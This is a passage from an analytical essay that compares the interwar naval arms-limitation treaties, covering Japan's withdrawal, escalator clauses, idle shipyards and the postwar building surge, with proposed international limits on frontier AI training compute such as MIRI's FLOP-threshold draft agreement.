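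Both governments called the agreement permanent, and the notes contain no procedure for leaving it. Germany denounced it on 27 April 1939 (the date in ibiblio's list of British diplomatic documents), four weeks after Britain promised to support Poland. WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* argues that the ratio had depended on Britain following a friendly policy. WW2DB's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* answers that the notes described the agreement as permanent and made clear when it could be modified. The agreement lasted less than four years, compared with more than thirteen for the Washington treaty, which any signatory could end.

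### The split in the Japanese navy

Japanese naval officers had disagreed about limits since the Washington conference. Katō Tomosaburō, who had accepted the 60 per cent ratio, became prime minister and built up a group of officers who thought Japan could not afford a naval race with the United States. His death in 1923 left them without a strong leader. Their opponents gathered around Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, who was no relation. According to Costlow, on the day Japan accepted the ratio, Katō Kanji shouted with tears in his eyes that war with America had begun and that Japan would have its revenge. Soon afterwards, Japan changed its official defence policy to treat the United States as an inevitable enemy rather than a hypothetical one.

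By 1930 Katō Kanji was chief of the naval staff, and he insisted that Japan's honour and safety required a full 70 per cent ratio in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi replied that a failed conference would set off a race that Japan could not win. In London, Henry Stimson hinted that the Americans and British might sign without Japan. Hamaguchi then went to Emperor Hirohito, who told him to make "every effort" to conclude a treaty quickly, and Katō had to concede. The decision caused a fistfight among the Japanese delegates in London, according to Dingman's history for the U.S. Naval Institute.

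The treaty still needed the approval of the Privy Council, which advised the emperor. Hamaguchi obtained it with the help of Japan's last surviving elder statesman and the navy's second most senior officer. He was killed for it, and over the next few years the officers who had supported him lost their influence. Many of those who had served in Britain or the United States retired in 1933 and 1934, just before the government had to decide whether to let the Washington treaty continue.

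Dingman thinks that years of bargaining over ratios also changed what navies meant to governments. The First World War had left people in 1921 doubting that fleets guaranteed national safety. By the mid-1930s governments had come to see the ratios as a measure of safety and national standing, which made it harder for Japan to accept 60 per cent and for Britain and the United States to concede parity.

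### Notice in one sentence

Japan first asked for a common upper limit in the talks of late 1934. According to a press report from that November on Papers Past, State Department officials expected Britain to stop seeking a technical compromise because Britain and the United States were drawing together against the Japanese demand.

On 29 December Ambassador Saito Hirosi delivered Japan's notice to Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state. The notice, printed in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), is a single sentence that cites Article XXIII and states that Japan intends to terminate the treaty, without giving a reason.

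Saito explained Japan's reasons in a separate message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish, or cut as far as possible, "aggressive war vessels". It had asked the other signatories to give notice jointly, and none had agreed. It also denied any intention of enlarging its navy.

The proposal favored Japan more than its wording suggested. Aggressive vessels presumably meant those that could carry a war across an ocean, which Japan needed less because it expected to fight near home. Hull (1934) replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that equal security did not require equal armament, because countries with different defensive needs could be equally safe with unequal fleets. The United States had two ocean coasts to defend, so a common limit would probably have left Japan stronger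 in the western Pacific.

The Japanese navy was delighted. Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported nine days earlier that senior officers had radioed the decision to squadrons, naval bases and admirals abroad. The London *Times*, quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, called the event "none the less grave because it was universally foreseen".

### How Article XXIII worked

Under the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), a government that wanted the treaty to end on the earliest possible date, 31 December 1936, had to give notice by 31 December 1934. Japan gave notice two days before that deadline. Missing it would have made little difference, because the treaty would then have ended two years after Japan gave notice.

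One country's notice ended the treaty for all five. Japan's notice therefore released the United States from the freeze on Pacific bases as well as from the limits on battleships. This rule suited a treaty built on ratios, since the other four could hardly have kept their fleets in proportion to a navy that no longer had a limit. It also meant that the other four had to negotiate a new treaty to keep any of the old limits.

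Article XXIII required a conference within a year of any notice, and the second London conference opened on 9 December 1935, about three weeks before that deadline. Neither Britain nor the United States put much effort into saving the system. President Roosevelt sent a diplomat and the head of the navy, whereas Hoover had sent two cabinet members in 1930, and Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin took no part in the talks. According to Dingman, each government already had a plan in case the talks failed. Britain was counting on its separate European agreements and on being able to send a fleet to its base at Singapore, and the United States was relying on a larger navy. Japan walked out in January, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

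### Ways to exceed a limit without leaving

For a government that felt threatened by an outsider, withdrawal was a slow remedy. The treaties contained several others.

| | Trigger | Delay | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922, Article XXI | A change affecting a signatory's security | None stated | A conference, with no right to exceed a limit |
| 1922, Article XXII | War | Notice | Suspension of most limits until the war ended |
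| 1930, Article 21 | New building by a country outside the three-power limits | Notice | More cruisers, destroyers or submarines |
| 1936, Article 25 | An oversized ship by a non-signatory | Three months | Larger ships and guns |
| 1936, Article 26 | Any other change affecting security | Three months | A different building programme that year, within the size limits |

The *Deutschland* was awkward for the signatories because, under the two articles from 1922, one that felt threatened by the ship could ask for a conference but could not build a battleship in response unless the others agreed to an amendment.

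The 1930 clause was the first true escalator clause. Under the text at NavWeaps, each of the three governments could decide for itself whether foreign building endangered it. It then told the other two how many extra tons it needed and why, and could build them. The other two could increase the same type of ship in proportion. But the clause did not cover capital ships, and it applied only to building by countries outside the three-power agreement, so Britain and the United States could not have used it against Japan's overweight cruisers.

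The 1936 treaty, whose text is also on NavWeaps, had no withdrawal clause. It relied more on its escalator clause, which let any signatory announce that it meant to exceed the limits if a non-signatory ordered or built a ship over them. The signatories then had three months to agree on keeping the increase as small as possible, after which each could act alone.

The three signatories of the Second London Naval Treaty used its escalator clause in 1938. Japan had started the *Yamato* behind rope screens, and none of the three had reliable figures for the ship. But the treaty set no standard of proof, and in June, less than eight months after the *Yamato* was laid down, they agreed to raise the battleship limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000. Ships took longer to change, and the next four American battleships, the *South Dakota* class, kept to the old limit and were cramped as a result. The United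 States designed the *Iowa* class for 45,000 tons and ordered the first of them in 1939. Britain planned six ships of about 40,500 tons and completed none.

Escalation therefore let governments respond quickly to a rival on paper and kept some limit in place for another year. But it could not make up for the time they had lost before they knew what the rival was building. War in September 1939 ended what remained of the system.

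### The American building laws

Roosevelt began rebuilding the American navy before Japan gave notice. In 1933 he ordered nearly $250 million of warship construction. The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 then authorised more than a hundred ships over eight years, to bring the navy up to its treaty limits, and more than a thousand aircraft. Congress still had to fund them year by year.

A second act, in May 1938, raised the authorised size of the fleet by about 20 per cent. In July 1940, a month after France fell, the Two-Ocean Navy Act added about 70 per cent more, or 1,325,000 tons. That was more than the roughly 1,190,000 tons that the treaties had allowed the United States for all its warships, from battleships to submarines.

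Japan had acted sooner. In November 1930, within weeks of the London treaty coming into force, its cabinet approved a programme of 39 ships to build the navy up to the limits Japan had just accepted. A second programme followed in 1934.

### Who was below strength in 1934

The countries that complied with the treaties were not behind in battleships when the limits ended, although critics say that compliance left them behind. Each of the three largest navies had as many battleships as it was allowed, and none could start another before 1937. Japan had given up its new battleships on the same terms as everyone else.

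Carriers and smaller ships are better evidence for the critics. After counting the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, the United States could still build 69,000 tons of carriers. By the end of 1934 it had finished only one more, the *Ranger*, of about 14,500 tons, and had recently started another two. The size of the 1934 act also indicates how much building permitted by the treaties the country had put off, although many of the ships were to replace old destroyers.

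The treaty text did, however, require some delays. The United States agreed not to start the last of its heavy cruisers before 1935, so that Japan would keep a better ratio for a few years. Britain agreed to complete no more than 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers before the end of 1936, about 27 per cent of its total cruiser allowance. British governments were short of money and might not have built more anyway, but the treaty would have prevented the Admiralty from doing so even if they had offered to pay.

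The two years' notice gave everyone the same time to prepare. The treaties forbade laying keels, but a navy could still draw up plans and order guns and armour. Britain made the best use of this, laying down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was allowed to. The United States and Japan did not start theirs until that autumn. The end of the treaties also freed Japan from having to report the size of its ships, so its secrecy about the *Yamato*, which would have broken the rules in 1936, was legal.

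### The closing window

A battleship took at least three years to build, so no navy that waited out the holiday and started in January 1937 could expect one before 1940. Most of the much larger American fleet authorised in 1940 arrived from 1943 onwards.

Japanese leaders knew this. The September 1941 document that Costlow quotes was background material to help officials answer questions at a conference with the emperor. It warned that the American navy would soon overtake Japan's. It added that British and Dutch defences in South-East Asia were slowly improving, so waiting would make a war harder to fight.

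This reasoning supports Costlow's charge that slow rearmament prolonged Japan's opportunity to attack. But the immediate pressure on Japan came from American rearmament. A country about to fall behind has more reason to strike when its rival builds quickly, so a slower American programme in 1940 might have given Japan less reason to hurry.

In passages that Costlow quotes, John Maurer calls it "a serious strategic blunder" for Britain and the United States to have tried to prolong the treaty system in the 1930s, when its collapse should have prompted them to rearm. He argues that their slow start let Japanese admirals imagine a fleet that could rival both navies. By 1941 it had also given those admirals a reason to attack before the two countries caught up.

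The treaties only set maximum fleet sizes. The United States and Britain could have built every cruiser, destroyer and carrier they were allowed, as Japan did, but Congress chose not to pay for them all. Costlow, drawing on Kaufman's history, argues that Congress held back because it expected further limits. If so, the treaties encouraged Congress to build fewer ships than they allowed.

That answer is fairly persuasive for the 1920s, when further conferences were likely, but weaker after December 1934. Once Japan had given notice, Congress had little reason to expect another round of cuts, and the 1936 treaty did not limit numbers. Maurer's criticism is strongest for these years, and it applies more to governments than to the treaties. The United States laid down its first new battleship two years and ten months after Saito delivered his note, and for the last ten of those months no treaty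 prevented it from starting one.

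## Idle shipyards and the building surge after the pause

By 1937 Britain had not started a battleship for fourteen years. A pause that long might weaken an industry so much that building restarts slowly. It might also lead to a sudden jump in capability when building resumes, if engines, steel and aircraft keep improving while nobody can use them in new ships. British yards provide the best evidence of weakening. The evidence for a jump comes mostly from the American fleet of the 1940s, and people who have examined it disagree about what it shows.

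### Work that merchant ships could not replace

Almost any shipyard could build a battleship's hull, but the armour, high-powered engines and gun mountings (the machinery that carried, turned and raised the guns) were harder to make. In *Planning and profits*, a thesis on Britain's private naval suppliers, Miller (2015) cites a historian who compared firms that could make a battleship's turret before 1914 to firms that could make spacecraft seventy years later, saying they were about as rare. Turrets and guns could account for 40 per cent of a warship's cost. Making them required special forges and assembly pits that were not used to build liners or cargo ships.

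The yards did well for a while after the First World War because shipowners were replacing ships that submarines had sunk. Then world trade fell short of expectations, and merchant orders dried up at about the same time as the Washington treaty ended most naval ones. A cargo ship that cost over £250,000 in 1920 cost under £60,000 by 1926.

| British private industry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
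| Large naval firms | 15 (1918) | 12 (end of 1933) |
| Makers of naval guns | 4 (1918) | 2 (1933) |
| Naval orders in hand | nearly £12 million (late 1921) | £721,000 (mid-1922) |
| Warships launched per year | 135,000 tons (five years before the war) | under 20,000 tons (1920 to 1935) |
| Shipyard workers without a job | very few (1920) | almost a third (end of 1923) |

The Coventry Ordnance Works, which made guns, closed in 1925, and Vickers absorbed Armstrong Whitworth soon afterwards. Beardmore tried to survive on cars, motorcycles, locomotives and aircraft, but was losing large sums by 1924 and collapsed in 1930. Palmer collapsed in 1933. Harland and Wolff of Belfast was the only newcomer. By 1933 three firms could still make armour, and only Vickers-Armstrong could make turret mountings.

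From the signing of the treaty to September 1931, the private yards shared two battleships, nine cruisers, nineteen destroyers and fifteen submarines. Ten more cruisers went to the state-owned Royal Dockyards. The Admiralty had to pay the dockyards' overheads whether or not they had work, so it was cheaper to keep them busy.

In the years after the Washington treaty, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined, according to Dingman's history for the U.S. Naval Institute. But destroyers and thinly armoured cruisers gave little work to the workshops that made thick plate and 16-inch turrets. Maiolo can therefore call British naval decline between the wars a myth without contradicting Miller, because a navy can stay ahead of its rivals while some of its suppliers go out of business.

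Naval Gazing blames the holiday for terrible damage to Britain's private battleship builders. The blame is fair for armour and heavy gun mountings, which only navies bought. The treaty is less to blame for the loss of ordinary shipyard workers, since the slump in merchant shipping would have put many of them out of work anyway.

### Paying for idle plant

The Admiralty tried several times to keep its suppliers in business. In 1924 it asked for a £5 million fund to give them work, but the Treasury cut the sum by two thirds and refused to renew it. The next year Chatfield, who then ran the navy's procurement, quietly agreed to pay armour makers a higher price on small orders to cover the cost of their idle plant. The government's auditor found out a year later, and the Treasury protested. In 1929 the Admiralty paid £60,000 under the scheme without ordering any armour, and the scheme collapsed.

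From 1926 fifteen shipbuilding firms met secretly as the Warshipbuilders' Committee, which shared out destroyer orders and later fixed prices more widely. The arrangement probably kept some yards open through the worst years, but it was expensive for the navy once orders returned, because it had few other firms to turn to. Miller estimates that profit margins on Admiralty work rose above 30 per cent in 1937.

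### Beatty's slower programme

Admiral Beatty warned in 1920 that workers with special warship skills were already dispersing, and that the longer Britain put off building, the harder it would be to replace them. Eustace Tennyson D'Eyncourt, the navy's chief designer, feared a serious shortage of trained staff if construction stopped completely. Beatty, a British delegate at the Washington conference, called for building to continue at a reduced pace instead of the holiday, according to Naval Gazing.

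A navy that replaces fifteen battleships every twenty years has to start three every four years. The Admiralty had priced its 1920 programme at about £9.4 million a ship, so by a rough calculation this pace would have cost around £7 million a year, an eighth of what Britain spent on its navy in the mid-1920s. Ships of 35,000 tons would have been cheaper. Since one battleship kept a yard busy for about four years, building at this pace would have occupied three yards continuously, along with the makers of armour and turrets.

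The Americans would not accept a slow programme of replacement building. According to a newspaper report of 19 November 1921 on Papers Past, they regarded a complete holiday, with no replacements, as essential. Hughes had already rejected merely regulating the race, and reasonably so, since nobody could be sure that a slow programme would stay slow.

British ministers had little reason to fight for Beatty's plan, because the American one saved more money. The minister who presented the navy's budget in March 1922 told the Commons that the government had hoped, at best, that new foreign programmes would end and some ships already begun would be cancelled. It had not imagined that it could avoid building its own first four or even eight replacement ships, and he said he was delighted that it had been wrong (Hansard (1922)).

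The treaty did include something like Beatty's plan. Its replacement tables spread new ships evenly over the years after 1931 to give the yards steady work, but the London treaty then postponed those ships too. In December 1935 Beatty, by then retired, complained that only three of Britain's fifteen capital ships dated from after the war. His article, as summarised in Papers Past, put the cost of repairing Britain's defences at £150 million unless the conference then meeting in London agreed on limits.

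### The *King George V* class

Britain started two battleships of the *King George V* class on the first day the treaties allowed it, and three more by July of that year. The orders went to the only five private yards still able to build capital ships, one to each. Together they were worth almost as much as all the naval work private industry had received between February 1922 and September 1931.

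Funding recovered faster than the supply of skilled workers. Lord Weir, an engineering manufacturer who advised the government, warned in 1936 that the most serious shortage was of skilled labour, and that precision work such as guns and mountings would make it worse. The following March he calculated that the navy needed at least 450 guns and mountings by 1940. In October 1937 Admiral Reginald Henderson, who ran procurement, told officials that for the next three years the navy could not complete its planned ships with all their guns, however many slipways it had. Some otherwise finished ships had to wait for guns.

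Armour was also scarce, and the makers did not want to pay for new plant. In 1936 the Admiralty asked Beardmore, which had survived as a steel and gun firm, to double its capacity to 9,000 tons of plate. Its new chairman, James Lithgow, turned down an interest-free loan because he expected the plant to have little commercial value by 1940. The Treasury paid for the plant instead. Lithgow was bargaining, but his reluctance was reasonable after the 1920s.

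The *King George V* contract overran its 1940 deadline by almost six months. Miller attributes the delay to how Britain distributed work and labour. As trade recovered, the naval yards also took merchant orders and ran out of workers, while many merchant yards had too few orders to justify training apprentices. Shortages of guns and armour slowed the whole naval programme and probably delayed the five *King George V*-class ships too, but it is hard to say by how much.

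Miller blames ministers more than the treaties. Officials had identified guns, mountings and armour as bottlenecks by 1933, but the cabinet insisted that rearmament should not disrupt normal business, and for years it did little about the bottlenecks. The treaties restricted new battleships, not new workshops, so a government that accepted the holiday could still have paid to keep its suppliers ready.

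Britain remained short of gun turrets during the Second World War, and its last battleship, the *Vanguard*, carried 15-inch turrets made for ships of the First World War.

### American and Japanese yards

All three navies could still build battleships after the gap. The *King George V* took just under four years from keel laying to entering service, the *North Carolina* about three and a half, and the much heavier *Yamato* a little over four. Japan built the *Yamato*, the largest battleship in history, straight after the holiday, so the holiday can hardly have destroyed the necessary skills.

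The countries differed more in how much they could build at once and how easily they could change their plans. Only the United States, for example, managed a late switch to 16-inch guns. *Navy General Board* lists industrial capacity and steady work for contractors among the reasons, along with politics and budget timing.

American yards had no more naval work than British ones in the 1920s, so past orders cannot explain the difference. But they had a much larger economy behind them, and Roosevelt's building laws gave them several years of work on cruisers, carriers and destroyers before battleship building resumed. British naval spending, by contrast, did not pass £60 million again until 1936.

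Japan was the poorest of the three, with an economy about 18 per cent the size of America's, but it had kept its naval yards busy with cruisers and refits. The navy also owned the Kure arsenal, which built the *Yamato*, so that yard did not depend on merchant orders. Japan's problem was low output, and it completed only two new battleships.

### Progress stored up during a pause

In debates about AI, overhang means progress that builds up during a pause and arrives quickly once the pause ends. The usual worry is about hardware. If governments banned more capable models for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train with far more computing power as soon as the ban ended, and abilities might jump towards the level they would have reached without it. Safety researchers and the public would then have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.

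In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs looking for a technology that some outside event had halted while its main input kept improving. The closest case he found was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts on it after 1939, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

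Heninger suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and talented workers leave a banned field. The input may also stop improving if the banned technology was one of its main uses. A reader of AI Impacts objected to the last point, arguing that computing power might keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier development paused.

Heninger's point about customers explains much of what happened to the navies' suppliers. Only navies bought battleship armour and heavy turrets, so the British industries that made them shrank as orders fell. Aircraft had many other buyers and improved throughout the holiday, so a carrier built in 1940 could carry far better aircraft than one built in 1927. If a moratorium leaves existing AI models in use, AI chips resemble aircraft more than armour, because running those models also takes chips.

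### The argument over American tonnage

Heninger had not considered the naval treaties when he wrote *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, but a commenter in the post's forum discussion proposed them as the missing example. The commenter used figures that put the American navy at 1,956,867 tons in 1940 and 11,267,550 in 1945, almost six times as much. The number of carriers rose more than eightfold, from 7.3 to 61.2, counting each small escort carrier as 30 per cent of a full-sized one.

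The commenter argued that carriers decided the Pacific war, and that aircraft designers had been making carriers more powerful during the years when navies built few ships. Japanese admirals had not planned for so many carriers. The commenter thought Japan would never have attacked if the United States had built carriers steadily.

Heninger looked at tonnage data for many navies from 1865 to 2011. He found something like overhang in the American data and perhaps the Italian, but not in any other great power's. He then discussed the data with the blogger behind Naval Gazing, who persuaded him not to trust it. The data seemed to mix warships with supply vessels and active ships with reserves, and some values looked wrong by a factor of ten. He concluded that no available dataset for the period was accurate to within a factor of two.

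The dataset was probably the one that Crisher and Souva describe in *Power at Sea*, since it covers the same years. They say it includes only active, armed ships, which conflicts with part of the criticism. But the American figure for 1940 still looks high. It is about 64 per cent above the 1,190,000 tons that the treaties had allowed for all American warships, and Congress authorised nothing larger until 1938. Old ships and a heavier measure of displacement could account for some of the gap. An update, *Power at sea 2.0* (2026), adds 20 variables and extends the series to 2025. It may make ship types easier to separate, though that would not correct any errors in the original entries.

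Heninger also made an objection that does not depend on the data. He wrote that the size of an industrial country's navy mostly reflects how much of its income it chooses to spend on one, which depends on the international situation. Another participant in the discussion argued similarly that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that with neither the treaties nor the war it would not have had more than thirty large carriers in 1945. This participant also thought the first commenter overrated carriers, saying that their aircraft sank only two battleships at sea.

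The timing of the surge supports the sceptics. The treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, but Congress did not order the huge expansion until July 1940, after France fell. A surge caused by stored-up progress should have begun sooner, and should also have appeared in Britain and Japan, which had paused on the same terms. Those countries were also at war, so war alone cannot explain why the American fleet grew so much more than theirs. The most likely reason is the size of the American economy.

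### More ships, better ships or lost ground regained

People who expect a surge after a pause may mean that developers will produce more systems, produce better ones, or catch up to where they would have been without the pause.

The naval record only weakly supports the idea that a pause leads to more units. The United States built an enormous number of carriers and smaller ships after 1940, but it did so because of the war. It completed ten new battleships between 1941 and 1944, whereas before the holiday the act of 1916 had authorised sixteen capital ships in three years. Work on all ten had begun before Pearl Harbor. According to Naval Gazing, no battleship laid down after its country entered a war ever served in that war.

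There is better evidence that individual ships and aircraft improved. The battleships of the 1940s had more efficient engines than those of 1922, and carriers had much better aircraft. But many of these gains came gradually while the limits were still in force. By the mid-1930s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute history, the US Navy was already planning on new submarines and carriers with twice the cruising range of earlier ones.

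Battleships did not advance as much in size. Soon after the Washington treaty, the naval architect Sir George Thurston argued, in an article reported in Papers Past, that a battleship using all the lessons of the war would need 57,000 tons. Only the *Yamato* class exceeded that. The *King George V* was smaller than the 48,000-ton battlecruisers Britain had ordered in 1921, and had smaller guns. Limits on the size of each ship outlasted the holiday, so this is not a clean test of what happens after a pause.

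The argument that navies caught up on missed building after the pause is the weakest, because they built far fewer new battleships than even the slow replacement schedule in the 1922 treaty would have produced.

| | New battleships due by 1942 under the 1922 tables | Built after the holiday and completed by 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 10 |
| Britain | 15 | 5 |
| Japan | 9 | 2 |

Part of the shortfall was deliberate, because once the war began all three navies needed steel and workers more urgently for things other than battleships. Still, three years after the schedule in the tables would have ended, they had completed 17 ships instead of 39. The commenter who first proposed the American fleet as an example of overhang did not expect it to catch up, writing that "overhang does not mean catch up". On that view, progress may be unusually fast just after a pause and still leave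 everyone behind where they would have been without one.

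## What a limit on AI training would count and leave out

The naval treaties limited ships, which governments could count and weigh. A moratorium on frontier AI training would limit a computation whose product is a computer file. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI, has drafted an international agreement for such a moratorium and cites the Washington treaty as one of its precedents.

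### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. The coalition would do this mainly by limiting the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

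| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other runs above 10^22 FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |

Post-training is further training that improves a model after its first large run, which developers call pre-training. Under the draft, any training of a model that predates the agreement is post-training.

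The thresholds have not changed since. An earlier text on the website If Anyone Builds It has the same figures but looser supervision, because a run could go ahead if the international agency did not reply within 30 days or ask for more time. The version Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in 2026 keeps the limits of 10^24 and 10^22, and MIRI's *Summary* restated the proposal in May 2026.

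These limits are far below the current frontier. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the cap. Models trained with much less compute, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, also exceed the cap. The Washington treaty's 35,000-ton cap was much closer to existing practice. Only one ship in service, the *Hood*, exceeded it, by 18 per cent.

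MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the cap is low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The negotiators of 1922, by contrast, knew what a 35,000-ton battleship could do.

Laws so far have set higher compute thresholds for milder purposes. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). An American order of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this as the first legal threshold of its kind. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start their controls anywhere from 10^21 to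 10^25 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty to show that governments have accepted limits below what they already had. The treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships by listing them by name, according to a footnote in their draft agreement. Scher and colleagues attribute the scrapping to the treaty's displacement limits, but the size limit didn't require any ship to be scrapped, and Britain kept the *Hood*, which exceeded it. Their draft leaves existing models in use, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so it resembles the building holiday more than the scrapping that came with it.

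### Builders, sites and building time

Few organisations can build a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks five leading developers, and the Washington treaty also had five signatories. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Many other organisations could therefore exceed a cap as low as 10^24 operations, whereas a yard that built cargo ships could not have produced a battleship's turrets.

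*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips. By 1933, battleship armour and turrets came from a similarly small number of British firms.

AI also needs large sites. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Scher says one H100 draws about as much electricity as an average home. The biggest sites take about two years to build, not much less than a battleship did.

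The naval comparison fails on timing, because the treaty banned the slow step and the AI draft allows it. Shipyards already existed in 1922, so the slow step was building the ship. In AI it is building the data centre, which the draft permits under supervision. Training is fast once the data centre exists. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 1.5 million H100s would take about eleven minutes, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take them four days.

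Those times are too short, because no single run could use so many chips without waste. But they roughly agree with Lee (2025), who calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, more than 20 times a month. A government that broke the naval holiday still had to wait about three years for its ship, whereas one that broke a training moratorium might wait only weeks for a model if its data centres were still running.

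### Whether AI has a tonnage

The R Street Institute claims that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. It argues that counting parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, in a way that reflects a model's ability is nearly impossible.

This may be true, but most of the treaty proposals count training operations instead. A supervisor can work out their number from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

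At low precision, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them working at half speed reach 10^22 operations in a little over a week. Chips work faster when they use less precise numbers, so a developer might argue that such operations should count for less. The MIRI draft rules this out by counting the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. The naval negotiators settled a similar question when they decided whether to count fuel in a ship's weight.

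FLOPs also track ability fairly well at any one time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best performance developers could reach by post-training models built with a given amount of computing. This ceiling rose quite consistently as computing increased. The scores of models without post-training were less regular, and a model often did worse than one from another family that had used less computing.

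*The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, objects that computing is not the same as ability and that ability is not the same as risk. Both points are right, but similar ones applied to tonnage, and governments still found it good enough to bargain over. The *Nelson* weighed about as much as other battleships of its time but was slower than some of them, and a ton of cruiser was worth much less in battle than a ton of battleship.

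FLOPs are harder to check after the fact than tonnage was. The dockyard at Gibraltar could measure the *Gorizia* years after Italy had declared its weight. A finished model's file shows how many parameters it has but not how long the developer trained it, so evidence of an oversized run would have to come from the data centre.

Developers could also keep some of the work out of the count through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the computing. Under the MIRI draft, using an old model to write training material does not seem to count as training, because it changes no parameters. The water in the *Nelson*'s side compartments was similarly left out of the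 ship's treaty tonnage. Inspectors could still refuse distillation in any run above 10^22 operations, since those runs may use only approved techniques.

R Street is therefore wrong that AI offers nothing to count. It has better grounds for its doubt about ability, because the ability that a given number of FLOPs can produce changes quickly from year to year.

### One model, many copies

A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, whereas every new battleship cost nearly as much as the one before it. Barnett (2026), who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, notes in *The Closing Window* that the parameters of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. Training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it.

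A cap on training is therefore a qualitative limit without a quantitative one. It restricts new models but not the number of copies in use, which depends on how many chips are available to run them. A similar naval treaty would have banned new battleship designs but let the powers build as many of the old types as they liked. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, quarterly sales would be almost 100 times larger in five years. A moratorium might well reduce demand, but the draft lets monitored factories go on making chips.

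The 5:5:3 ratio has no obvious counterpart in AI either. Anyone can download an open model, so governments that wanted to fix their relative strength would have to agree on each country's share of chips.

Copying also makes a model much harder to give up than a ship. A navy could remove a battleship's guns and break up its hull, and anyone could see the result. Barnett calls the verified deletion of a model an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves earlier versions, so a developer could easily keep one. Even an honest government could not prove that it had deleted everything. This is a strong reason to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model in the first place, and it explains why MIRI emphasizes limits on training so heavily.

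### Refitting a finished model

Navies improved their old battleships through refits, and developers can improve existing models through post-training or by using more computing power for inference (running the finished model), for example by letting it work longer on each question. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, use both methods.

Much of the progress in AI now comes from these methods. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) attributes GPT-5's advantage to this post-training and adds that a small model with enough inference can beat a larger one at reasoning tasks.

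Epoch AI also combines many tests into a single index of ability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The comparison does not separate the effects of post-training and inference, and developers were also improving their data. But the gap is large, and a ban only on big pre-training runs would have left much of this progress legal.

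*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues the opposite, that post-training can only bring out abilities a model acquired in pre-training. If so, pre-training limits an old model much as the hull limited an old battleship. The success of reasoning models does not disprove this, since the abilities may already have been there, but it suggests that the limit can be well above what a model can do when pre-training ends.

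MIRI's limit on post-training is meant to close this route, and it looks strict. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated how best to divide training compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, so the exact shares may not apply to them. But MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP is only 2.5 per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, and 0.02 per cent of that used to train Grok 4. By comparison, the 3,000 tons that the Washington treaty allowed for refits came to 9 per cent of the displacement of a battleship like the *Maryland*.

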